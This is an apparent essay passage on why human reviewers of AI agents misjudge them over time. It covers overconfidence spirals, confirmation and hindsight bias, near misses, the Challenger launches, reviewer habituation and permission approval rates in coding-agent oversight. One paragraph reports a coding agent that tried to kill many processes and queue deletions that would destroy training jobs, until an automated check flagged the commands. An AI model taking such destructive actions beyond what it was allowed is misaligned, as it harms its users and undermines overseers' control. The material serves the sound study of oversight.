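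The underestimate also grows with the penalty for the wrong latitude. It would settle at 0.333 instead of 0.276 if the penalty were 20% heavier, and at 0.225 if it were half as heavy. Under a heavier penalty, the reviewer's mistake worsens the outcome more, and the reviewer blames the AI for the extra loss as well. If the reviewer overrated their own skill by more than 0.25, the squared penalty would become so steep that the underestimate would grow without limit. Heidhues and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the penalty never gets that steep.

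Underrating one's own skill does less harm than overrating it. Suppose the reviewer thinks their skill is 0.3 instead of 0.5. The first results are better than they expected, so they credit the AI and overestimate its quality by 0.276. They then allow it too much latitude and results get worse, so their overestimate drops to 0.142, before rising to 0.181 and settling at 0.171. Their initial mistake is larger than the overconfident reviewer's, but it leads to bad results that partly correct it. In the end, this reviewer loses 0.03 per result by giving the AI the wrong latitude, compared with 0.08 for the overconfident one.

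Heidhues and colleagues cite work on a similar spiral in management, the "set-up-to-fail syndrome", in which a manager responds to disappointing work by tightening control and assigning duller tasks. The employee loses motivation and does worse, which seems to prove the manager right. In this model, an AI has no motivation to lose, so the reviewer misses out only on the work the AI could have done well with more latitude.

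The spiral arises when the reviewer decides how much latitude to give the AI, because the right amount depends on the quality of the AI alone. If the best decision depended only on the combined ability of reviewer and AI, such as how much work the two should take on together, the reviewer would overrate themselves and underrate the AI by the same amount, and so still make the right choice.

### Why the error goes unnoticed

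Heidhues and colleagues prove that a long record of results need not reveal to an overconfident reviewer that something is wrong. Once the reviewer's belief has settled, results vary around the expected average exactly as they would by chance. Even a reviewer who had unlimited data and checked the whole distribution of surprises would find nothing odd.

Varying the latitude would expose the problem. To explain the results, the reviewer has to assume an AI quality of 0.629 when latitude is 0.8, but 0.524 when latitude is 0.524. A reviewer who regularly alternated between weeks of high and low latitude would therefore find that no single estimate of the AI's quality explained both sets of results. An overconfident reviewer has no reason to alternate, because the high-latitude weeks look like a waste to them.

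The reviewer might give up on the AI before anyone discovers this. Heidhues and colleagues also find that when people can leave for another task, growing pessimism can make them leave too easily. If that applies to AI oversight, overconfident reviewers would keep switching AI systems, disappointed by each.

The most questionable assumption is that the reviewer never doubts their own skill. Heidhues and colleagues defend it as a simple stand-in for people's well-documented reluctance to think less of themselves. They also show that overconfidence can come from the feedback itself if people take too much credit. When researchers ask married couples what share of the chores they each do, the answers typically add up to more than 100%. In the model, a reviewer who overestimated their contribution relative to the AI's by 0.4 would come to overrate their skill by 0.2, the same amount as in the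 example.

### Laboratory tests

Experiments have tested whether people fall into this spiral and whether they hold on to their self-image as firmly as the theory assumes. None of these experiments involved overseeing an AI.

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, gave 171 men at the University of Bonn an intelligence test and asked how well they thought they had done compared with the others. The men then had four attempts to guess a hidden number between −10 and 10. Their payoff was higher if they had done well on the test, if the number was high, and if their guess was close to the number. After each guess they saw their payoff, and they had a table for working out which combinations of test rank and number could explain it. The number corresponds to the AI's quality, and the guess to the latitude an overseer gives the AI.

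In half the rounds, the men saw payoffs based on their latest guess. In the others, they kept seeing payoffs based on their first guess, so they had nothing new to learn from and their later mistakes could not mislead them. The table shows how far the average guess was from the hidden number.

| Guess | Overconfident, new feedback | Overconfident, no new feedback | Underconfident, new feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
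| Second | 3.7 too low | 3.1 too low | 3.1 too high |
| Third | 4.2 too low | 2.7 too low | 1.7 too high |
| Fourth | 4.5 too low | 2.7 too low | 1.6 too high |

As the theory predicts, new feedback made overconfident men more wrong and underconfident men less wrong, and the error was larger among those who overrated themselves more. This is good evidence that feedback made a bias grow, though only over four guesses and with almost no noise in the payoffs.

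The effect on overconfident men was about 40% smaller than predicted, largely because the men began to doubt how well they had done on the test. On average, they overrated their rank by 29.4 percentiles beforehand and by 16.5 afterwards. In a second version, 155 men's payoffs depended on somebody else's test result. Those who overrated that person ended up about 1.1 points closer to the hidden number than men who overrated themselves. People seem to find it easier to correct a wrong assumption when it doesn't flatter them.

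In an online test reported in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020) found a weaker effect. They gave people five short quizzes and told them that a computer would mark a fixed proportion of their correct answers as wrong. The computer did this to half of the correct answers, but participants saw only their total marks. The researchers analysed data from 189 people and inferred their beliefs about the marking from how much they would pay to take a fairly marked quiz.

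In the researchers' statistical model, overconfident people's estimate of the share of correct answers that the computer accepted fell by only 0.05 over the five rounds. A direct comparison of the first and last rounds showed no significant change. Overconfident people cut the time they spent on each quiz by 14 seconds more per round than other participants did, which fits the idea that they saw less point in trying. Underconfident people did not show the predicted pattern.

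The longest test most resembled an overseer's situation, because people learned only whether each result was good or bad. For *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning* (2023), Özyılmaz asked 128 students to choose how much to invest in a project, from 0 to 100. The profit depended on the investment, the project's unknown quality and the student's rank on an intelligence test. Over 1,000 periods, the students made 28 decisions and learned whether profits had beaten the company's expectations. An on-screen report calculated what the feedback implied about the project for each rank a student might have.

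Özyılmaz counted students as overconfident only if they were certain that they ranked in a higher fifth of the group than they did. These 42 students began by investing slightly too much, grew pessimistic about their projects, and ended up investing an average of about 42 when the best amount was 53. Students who had considered their true rank possible ended up close to the best amount.

So a long series of noisy successes and failures made overconfident people's decisions worse, even with the statistics done for them. But the spiral did not appear. The theory predicts larger errors when people's own choices generate the feedback. Feedback depended on the student's own investment in half the sessions and on a fixed investment of 100 in the other half, and Özyılmaz found no such difference between them. Each half had only about 20 overconfident students, so the experiment could have missed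 a modest difference.

The students became less overconfident about their rank here too, and 22% of the overconfident ones came to consider their true rank possible. Most still ruled it out after 1,000 periods. Perfect Bayesian learners with the same beliefs about themselves would have learned almost nothing about their rank and invested about 36.

### Two hundred rounds of evidence

People can also hold wrong assumptions about things other than their own ability. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) studied a common mistake in statistical reasoning and gave people ample opportunity to learn from experience.

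They told 64 students that 15 of 100 projects were successes and 85 were failures. A computer picked a project at random and ran a test on it that gave the right answer 80% of the time. The students had to say how likely the project was to be a success if the test was positive. By Bayes' rule, the answer is

(0.15 × 0.80) ÷ (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 41%

Many people answer 80%. They confuse the test's reliability with the chance that the project is a success, and ignore how rare successes are. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. A code reviewer could easily make the same mistake. If 15% of changes have a security flaw and a scanner is right 80% of the time, only 41% of the changes it flags are flawed.

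At first, 56% of the students answered 80% after a positive test and 20% after a negative one, which are the answers that result from ignoring the base rate completely. The students then repeated the task for 200 rounds, with a new project each time. After every round they saw the test result and whether the project had succeeded, and the screen listed all past rounds. They saw every outcome whatever they had answered, unlike an overseer with selective feedback.

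The average answer for a positive test fell from 64% to 54%, and most of that improvement came in the first 100 rounds. By the end, a typical student had seen about 59 positive tests, and roughly 24 of them were successes. A student who expected 80% would have predicted 47 successes. Even so, 13% of the students answered exactly 80% and 20% in both the first round and the last.

Another 64 students did the same task without being told how many projects were successes or how reliable the test was. They had to rely on experience, and their average answer reached 46%, which was closer to the truth than the informed group's average. The difference came from informed students who had begun by ignoring the base rate. The rest of the informed group did about as well as the uninformed group.

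In the *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel say they found no earlier experiment that gave people both the figures and repeated feedback on the same problem. Previous studies usually gave only one of the two, so they could not show whether having the figures interferes with learning from experience.

The average error fell from 23 points to 13, so feedback corrected nearly half of it, but the rest persisted. The self-defeating spiral could not occur in this experiment, because a wrong answer did not affect which projects and tests the students saw next. The experiment also cannot show whether the students became surer of their wrong answers over the 200 rounds, which would count as entrenchment.

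### Confidence and attention

To find out why the informed students learned so little, Esponda and colleagues varied the task for new groups. After the first round, they told one group that its answers were wrong, but not what the right answers were. Two other new groups saw a running table with the count of each combination of test result and outcome, and the success rate so far.

| What people had | Average answer after 200 rounds (correct: 41%) |
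|---|---|
| The figures | 54% |
| No figures | 46% |
| The figures, and news that their first answer was wrong | 43% |
| The figures, and a running table | 44% |
| No figures, and a running table | 41% |

A single message helped more than 200 rounds of outcomes had without it. It worked about as well for people who had ignored the base rate as for everyone else, so those people were able to learn from the outcomes but had apparently seen no need to before the message.

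Esponda and colleagues measured this lack of interest by letting other groups lock in their answers at any point. Locking in ended the task but didn't let people leave early. Of the people given the figures, only half went past 20 rounds, and 4% watched all 200. Of those not given the figures, 94% went past 20 rounds and 31% watched all 200. Twenty rounds include about six positive tests, which is far too few to settle the question.

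Stopping early does not always show misplaced confidence. In the group given the figures, people who ignored the base rate stopped no earlier than the others, some of whom may have stopped because they already had a good answer. But 12 people who never moved from 80% and 20% locked in their answers after 61 rounds on average. By then they would have seen about 18 positive tests, with about seven successes among them, while their answer implied 14 successes.

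A simple learning model separates the effects of confidence and attention. It treats a person's latest answer as a weighted average of their first answer and the success rate they have seen:

latest answer = (c × first answer + a × n × observed rate) ÷ (c + a × n)

Here n is the number of positive tests so far, c is how many observations the first answer is worth to the person, and a is the share of results they take in. Esponda and colleagues estimated that students with the figures behaved as if their first answer was worth about four observations (c = 4.2) and they had noticed one result in ten (a = 0.10). For students without the figures, the estimates were c = 2.2 and a = 0.18.

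With those values, 59 positive tests would move an answer from 64% to about 51%, slightly further than it actually moved. If the same people had taken in every result, they would have reached about 43%. Their confidence in the first answer mattered because they ignored most of the results; all 59 together would have outweighed it. Likewise, a log of hundreds of past outcomes would not be enough by itself to correct an overseer's wrong assumption, because the overseer could ignore most of them.

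Some people did learn why their first answer had been wrong. After summaries had brought nearly everyone close to the right answer, the two original groups received a new problem with different figures and no feedback. About 25% of those who had known the original figures ignored the base rate, compared with 47% of those who had not. The average answers of both groups were still far from correct.

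### Mistakes that feel like right answers

Esponda and colleagues argue that errors last longest when people don't suspect them. They tested this with a different problem, in which a person and a computer voted on whether to take a safe $6 or a gamble that paid either $10 or nothing. The gamble went ahead only if both voted for it, and the computer voted for it only when it was going to pay $10. Voting for the gamble was therefore risk-free, but most people didn't notice this and voted according to how much risk they liked.

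Two groups of 130 people saw, over 99 rounds, what others had earned from each vote. One group knew the payoffs and the computer's rule from the start, while the other had to learn them from experience. In the last round, 57% of the informed group voted correctly, compared with 75% of the other group. The informed group had also been more confident in their first vote (3.8 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale).

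The researchers then described the same choice in a deliberately complicated way. People with all the information were now less sure of their first vote, and 70% of them voted correctly in the last round, close to the 73% in the matching group without all of it. Making the problem look harder helped people learn, presumably because they no longer thought they understood it.

Overseers may be most at risk from assumptions about AI that seem too obvious to check. One is that an AI is more likely to be right when it sounds sure. In an experiment described later, people failed to learn that an AI was less likely to be right when its confidence signal was higher.

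## Outcomes misread and misremembered

A reviewer who holds the right assumptions and sees every outcome can still learn the wrong thing by misreading or misremembering some of those outcomes. Someone who trusts an AI agent may blame its failure on a supplier's outage, or forget the failure within a month. Careful reasoning can't correct these errors, because it starts from the outcomes as the reviewer read or remembered them.

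### Reading failures as successes

In the 1999 article *First Impressions Matter*, the economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag modelled a person who sometimes misreads evidence against their belief as support for it. The person weighs two possibilities and receives a series of signals, which point to the true one more often than not. They always read a signal correctly when it agrees with their current belief, but have a fixed chance of misreading a signal that disagrees as one that agrees. They don't know they do this, and they apply Bayes' rule correctly to the signals as they read them.

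Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether an agent is careful or careless and starts out undecided. A careful agent has a good week 60% of the time, and a careless one 40% of the time. The reviewer multiplies their odds that the agent is careful by 1.5 after each week they read as good, and divides them by 1.5 after each week they read as bad. But they misread one in three of the weeks that contradict their current leaning, taking bad weeks as good while they lean towards "careful" and good weeks as bad while they lean towards "careless".

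| Week | What happened | How the reviewer reads it | Reviewer's belief in "careful" | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Good | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | Bad | Good | 69% | 50% |
| 3 | Good | Good | 77% | 60% |
| 4 | Bad | Bad | 69% | 50% |
| 5 | Bad | Bad | 60% | 40% |
| 6 | Good | Good | 69% | 50% |

Three good weeks and three bad ones cancel out, but the reviewer ends up 69% sure that the agent is careful. If the first week had been bad, the same number of good and bad weeks could have left the reviewer 69% sure that the agent was careless.

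The wrong belief can last for ever if misreading is common enough. Suppose the agent is in fact careless, so 60% of its weeks are bad. A reviewer who thinks it careful and misreads a share q of the bad weeks will read 0.4 + 0.6 × q of all weeks as good. When q is above one in six, that is more than half, and the reviewer's confidence tends to grow. In general, a wrong belief can become permanent when

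q > 1 − 1 ÷ (2θ)

where θ is the share of signals that point to the truth. Below that threshold, the wrong belief eventually gives way.

If reviewers misread one in three contrary weeks, about a quarter of those who started undecided would become permanently convinced that the careless agent was careful. They would read 60% of its weeks as good, the same share they expect from a careful agent, so they would have no reason to suspect a mistake. Clearer evidence gives some protection. If θ were 90% instead of 60%, a reviewer would have to misread 44% of contrary weeks before the error could become permanent.

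The threshold is lower in the main coding example. Explaining a failure away has the same effect as never noticing it, so misreading more than one failure in eight would strengthen the reviewer's mistaken belief.

Rabin and Schrag's fixed misreading rate is a simplification, because a slightly slow page load is easier to misread than a crashed website. In *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) combined a learning model with an experiment on how people judge financial advisers. They found that confirmation bias reinforced first impressions, and their results support the idea that people use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe.

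### Research that supports the wrong answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, looked for the same bias in people checking an AI's answers. Their experiment belongs to scalable oversight, a field that seeks ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions each over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and the invented language Lojban, so few participants could answer them unaided.

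Participants first stated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and stated their probabilities again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without help from AI, and gave another estimate. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

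The research questions didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. None of the three preregistered comparisons showed a significant difference. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people who accepted every answer without any research would have done about as well. Experts later judged that only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

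The results for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong are the most relevant to entrenchment. Participants became more confident in its wrong answers after seeing them, and again after their research. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI, and one wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. But if sources are informative and people read them correctly, research should on average make people less sure of wrong answers. The increase therefore suggests that participants gave too much weight to whatever agreed with the AI. It could also mean that online sources were misleading on several of the 12 questions. Both groups saw the AI's answer before their research, so the experiment can't show how people would have read the same sources without it.

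In an earlier experiment, described in an extended version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer four questions each and let them question a chatbot whose initial answers were right 75% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the chatbot's. Half had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. The planned tests found no overall benefit from this. An exploratory analysis found that these people were more accurate than the other half when the chatbot was wrong, though their stated probabilities were less accurate overall, as measured by the Brier score.

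Some participants caught the chatbot's mistakes by questioning it. In 72 cases, participants answered correctly although the chatbot's initial answer had been wrong. In 40 of those, they had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the chatbot simply gave the right answer this time.

These experiments tested how people read evidence about one answer at a time, not whether a long record of right and wrong answers would have made them more careful. The AI was also much weaker than current systems, though a stronger one would give people better reasons to trust it and make its remaining errors harder to find.

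### Remembering a better forecast

Even an overseer who reads an outcome correctly may misremember what they expected. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how likely each of four endings had been. People who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Groups who had read of a different ending also rated that ending as more likely. The effect remained when people were asked to answer as if they didn't know the ending.

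That experiment compared different people, but Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then tested whether individuals misremember their own forecasts. They asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of various results from President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall those estimates. Most students recalled higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened.

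This hindsight bias can lead overseers to remember good judgement they never showed. Suppose a reviewer gives each of 100 changes a 95% chance of success, and 90 succeed. The reviewer was overconfident by five percentage points and, because every forecast was the same, showed no ability to tell which changes would fail. Suppose memory then shifts each forecast a fifth of the way towards what happened. The reviewer now remembers saying 96% for the changes that succeeded and 76% for the ones that failed.

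The average remembered forecast is 94%, so the overconfidence seems to have been four points instead of five. The larger distortion is in discrimination, because the reviewer now remembers doubting exactly the ten changes that failed and may conclude that they should trust their instincts more. Only a record of the original forecasts would show that they had no such doubts.

### Managers who remember doing well

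People can also misremember results. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied managers who competed repeatedly in a contest that could greatly affect their pay. After each round, the managers learned how they had performed relative to the others. They still made overconfident predictions about their next result and remembered their past results as better than they were. Managers who made one of these errors also tended to make the other.

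This is strong evidence that overconfidence can persist through repeated feedback. The managers were experienced, they had money at stake, and a relative ranking is much harder to misread than a slow web page. Huffman and colleagues consider their findings consistent with theories of motivated belief, in which people distort their memories to protect a flattering view of themselves. Overconfidence could also cause the memory errors, since a manager who has forgotten a result but feels talented will probably guess high. The economist Conlon notes that people make similar pairs of errors, one in memory and one in expectation, about their self-control and about stock-market returns.

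Forgetting a failure does almost as much harm as misreading it, but a reviewer can usually look it up in a log. The managers' company presumably kept their rankings too, yet the managers still remembered better ones. An agent's failure is less personal than a manager's own ranking, so a reviewer may have less reason to forget it, at least when somebody else approved the change.

### Near misses

People sometimes record near-disasters as successes. For example, an agent might delete the wrong folder when that folder happens to be empty. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations find it hard to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and so feel safer.

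In one of their experiments, people evaluated a fictional manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned space mission because of time pressure. The mission succeeded, failed, or developed a serious problem that did no harm only because the spacecraft happened to be in a lucky position. Participants rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one. They showed the outcome bias described earlier even though they could see that luck had prevented the harm.

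In a second experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive it through dangerous weather. Everyone saw data on failures, and those who also read about earlier near misses took more risks. Earlier safe drives are some evidence that driving is safe, so taking slightly more risk might be reasonable. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and propose that near misses encourage risky choices by lowering the felt risk.

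The effect depends on how people interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimated later danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but became more cautious when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, Peter Madsen and his co-authors found that NASA recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety relative to other goals and when a project's importance was clear.

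Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters. A reviewer can learn little about a disaster risk of one in 1,000 from 300 runs without a disaster. But if there are ten near misses for every disaster, the chance of 300 runs without a near miss is only about 5%. The reviewer would therefore very probably have a warning by then, unless they had recorded near misses as successes.

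Automated checks can make near misses visible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which the agent tried to kill large numbers of processes and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic lists this as a prevented incident, but it is also evidence of what the agent will attempt.

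### The Challenger launches

The best-known case of near misses becoming routine is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the decisions behind the launch in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

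Engineers had found gas damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any such damage. But the shuttle had returned safely, and tests suggested a seal could lose much more material and still work, so the engineers and their managers classed the damage as an acceptable risk. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return seemed to confirm their analysis. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, most of those involved believed they were following the rules, and what counted as normal changed a little at a time.

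The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather might stop the seals from working. Their evidence looked weak, partly because the discussion concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the flights without damage. Seals had been damaged on all four flights launched at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 launched in warmer weather. The flights without damage were useful as evidence only if their launch temperatures had been recorded.

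Vaughan chose a case that ended in disaster, so it can't show how often people tolerate similar warnings without harm. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were, a problem she discusses. Still, the launches are a real example of experts who saw the outcomes, examined the damage and became more comfortable with it over several years.

### When reviewers approve more

People who oversee coding agents also tend to approve more of the agents' work over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to open-source projects during seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 37% in the later half. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

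A rise in approval rates could reflect warranted trust in better agents or a gradual loss of care, and the rates alone don't show which. Either could explain why the reviewer in the coding example goes from approving 75 of 100 changes to approving 82.

| | Sound changes approved | Unsound changes approved | Total approved | Approved changes that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 75 | 92% |
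| Later, if the agent improved | 77 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 82 | 94% |
| Later, if the reviewer grew careless | 62 of 70 | 20 of 30 | 82 | 91% |

The careless reviewer and the reviewer with the better agent approve the same number of changes, and their success rates differ by only three percentage points, even though the careless reviewer approves four times as many unsound changes.

Yu and colleagues favour carelessness, which they call habituation, as the explanation. As reviewers gained experience, their comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last. Those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

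The comments are ambiguous evidence, though. Reviewers comment on code partly because they find faults in it, so better code should also attract fewer comments and more approvals. The comparison with human-written changes is consistent with either better agents or misplaced trust. A statistical analysis attributed the rise to individual experience instead of the date, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two are hard to separate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the agents' code quality. They also had no record of what happened to the changes after approval, so the study can't show whether good outcomes caused the rise.

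Anthropic's figures on Claude Code, described at the beginning, have a similar problem. Anthropic sees experienced users' more frequent interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. But when it used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions, it found that users made only 32% of them to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. More frequent interruptions therefore don't necessarily mean that users are catching more mistakes.

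The rise in automatic approval among experienced users is equally hard to interpret. Claude Code originally required permission before each action, so some users may simply have been changing a setting they disliked. But the longest stretches of unsupervised work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic suggests that growing trust was one of several causes.

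By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. That could be the right rate if nearly all the requests were harmless. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They may examine a plan more closely because it arrives once, at the start of a task, while permission requests interrupt the work dozens of times a day.

A better test is to plant an error and see who catches it. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code and, partway through, received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered at least 50 requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

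Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automated checks the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who had answered 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. If the decline is real, it is drift, because the dangerous commands did not become safer during the session. But the study doesn't establish whether testers relaxed because earlier requests had turned out to be harmless or because they were tired of answering them.

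## What years of outcomes do to doctors and forecasters

Studies of people reviewing coding agents cover a few months at most, and some cover a single session. Research on doctors, lawyers and weather forecasters can show how a much longer series of outcomes affects judgement. None of them was overseeing an AI, but they make uncertain judgements and see the results for decades.

### Kind and wicked environments

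The psychologist Robin Hogarth had traced unjustified confidence to selective feedback in his work with Einhorn, and he later argued that the value of experience depends on the environment in which people learn. He called an environment kind if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked if it is missing or misleading. His best-known example is a New York physician of the early 20th century who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician examined patients' tongues with his fingers without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was infecting people. More experience could only have made him more confident in his ability to predict the disease.

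In 2015 Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer made the distinction more exact by defining an environment as kind if the outcomes people learn from are a fair sample of the situations in which they will use what they learn. A noisy environment can still be kind. A code reviewer who sees what happens to every change learns slowly but in the right direction. A reviewer who sees only what happens to approved changes, or who misses most failures, is in a wicked environment.

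In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the good intuitions of firefighters, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. What the expert can observe must be stably related to what happens next, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those relationships through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

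Feedback can vary within a single profession. Kahneman pointed out that anaesthetists soon see the effects of their actions, while radiologists seldom learn about the tumours they missed.

### Obstetricians after a complication

In *Heuristics in the Delivery Room* (2021), the health economist Manasvini Singh examined 86,345 deliveries by 231 physicians at two hospitals over 21 years. She found that after a delivery with complications, physicians were more likely to use the other method, vaginal or caesarean, for their next patient. They did this even though obstetricians get plenty of practice and see results quickly, which would seem to help them learn well.

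In Singh's study, complications in a caesarean made a vaginal delivery 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely for the next patient, and complications in a vaginal delivery made a caesarean 0.1 to 1.1 points more likely, according to UMass Amherst, her university at the time. At most, then, a complicated caesarean changed the method for about one in 42 of the next patients. The effect is often quoted as 3.4% to 3.6%, which makes it sound larger because these are relative increases, and the highest that Singh's statistical models produced. About 70% of the deliveries were vaginal, so 2.4 points is a relative increase of 3.4%.

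The effect was also brief. Li and Colby (2021) report in *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, a commentary published with the study, that only the immediately preceding delivery had any influence, and only within 72 hours. If physicians had learned something useful about caesareans, the effect would presumably have lasted longer.

Psychologists call this pattern win-stay, lose-shift. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* describes people using it in the children's game, where it makes them predictable and so easier to beat. The rule needs no memory beyond the last result, which is also its weakness. Suppose a reviewer chooses between two coding agents, switching after every failure and staying after every success. In the long run:

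share of work given to the better agent = worse agent's failure rate ÷ sum of both failure rates

If one agent fails 5% of the time and the other 20%, the better one gets 0.20 ÷ 0.25, or 80%, of the work. That share stays at 80% even after 10,000 outcomes, although someone who kept count would have dropped the worse agent long before then.

People follow the rule only part of the time. *Investigation of Biases and Compensatory Strategies Using a Probabilistic Variant* describes a card-sorting experiment in which participants used it less as outcomes became more random. This is sensible because a single loss is then weaker evidence. The obstetricians departed from their usual choices only slightly.

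Each overreaction faded within days, but the tendency to overreact apparently lasted throughout physicians' careers. Li and Colby report that more experienced physicians followed the rule more often, and that physicians who relied on it more had worse patient outcomes over time. Experienced physicians may differ from junior ones in other ways, such as taking harder cases, so this doesn't prove that years of outcomes strengthened the habit.

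The finding held up across 2,560 versions of Singh's statistical model. But all of them used the same records, and as the health economist Bapu Jena notes in Tradeoffs, those records come from one state and don't include the original birth plan. They can't show for certain that a physician changed the plan because of the previous patient.

Singh writes in The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions* that it is debatable whether such shortcuts should be called biases, since nobody knows how the other choice would have turned out. But Li and Colby describe some evidence of harm in her data. Deaths of mothers or babies and later outpatient visits increased slightly when physicians switched after a complication.

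Lawsuits seem to have a similarly brief effect. Dranove and Watanabe (2009), in *Influence and Deterrence*, found that obstetricians performed very slightly more caesareans for a short time after lawyers contacted them or their colleagues.

### A year of caution after one bleed

Some reactions last much longer. The drug warfarin prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but it can cause dangerous bleeding. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) used Ontario records to find 530 physicians who had a patient bleed seriously on warfarin and who treated other patients with atrial fibrillation in the 90 days before and after. The study compared one patient each physician treated before the bleed with one treated after it, then repeated the comparison for later periods with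 slightly fewer physicians.

The odds of a prescription are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one. An odds ratio below 1 means prescribing fell. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a rate, assuming that 48% of patients got warfarin before the bleed.

| Days after the bleed | Odds ratio | Patients prescribed warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 | 42% |
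| 91–180 | 0.60 | 36% |
| 181–270 | 0.61 | 36% |
| 271–360 | 0.72 | 40% |

These physicians prescribed another heart drug as often as before, so they had not simply become reluctant to prescribe. More than 90% of the patients were at high risk of stroke by the guidelines of the time. Physicians were probably already giving warfarin to too few people, and one bad outcome led them to prescribe it even less for up to a year.

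One patient's bleed should hardly change a physician's estimate of bleeding risk. If 30 of 1,000 patients in a trial bled, adding one more who bleeds raises the estimate from 3.0% to 3.1%. A physician who relied on their own last 20 patients, of whom this was the first to bleed, would raise it from zero to 5%.

Choudhry and colleagues also looked at physicians whose patients had a stroke while not taking warfarin. These physicians did not prescribe warfarin more often afterwards to a statistically significant degree, though they should have if physicians learned equally from the harms of treating and of not treating. Choudhry and colleagues suggest that physicians regret harm from a treatment they gave more than harm from withholding one.

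That is plausible, but the evidence for the asymmetry is weaker than for the reaction to bleeds. In the second half of the year after a stroke, the odds of prescribing were 22% to 23% higher than before the stroke. The study could reliably detect only increases of about 30% or more, so it may have missed a moderate response.

Prescribing warfarin is a good example of a wicked environment even without that asymmetry. Physicians can see a bleed and readily attribute it to the drug, but they can't see the strokes it prevented. A physician who prescribes less warfarin after a bleed also sees fewer patients do well on it, as in the hot stove effect.

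A much larger study found a far smaller reaction. *Assessing the impact of colonoscopy complications on use of colonoscopy* (Keating, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) followed 30,704 American primary care physicians, of whom 4,864 had a patient who suffered a serious bleed or a perforated bowel after a colonoscopy. Colonoscopies among these physicians' other patients were 2.1% lower in the second quarter after the event and then returned to the expected rate. The dip appeared in only one quarter out of four, but it is unlikely to be a fluke because it was well outside its margin of error.

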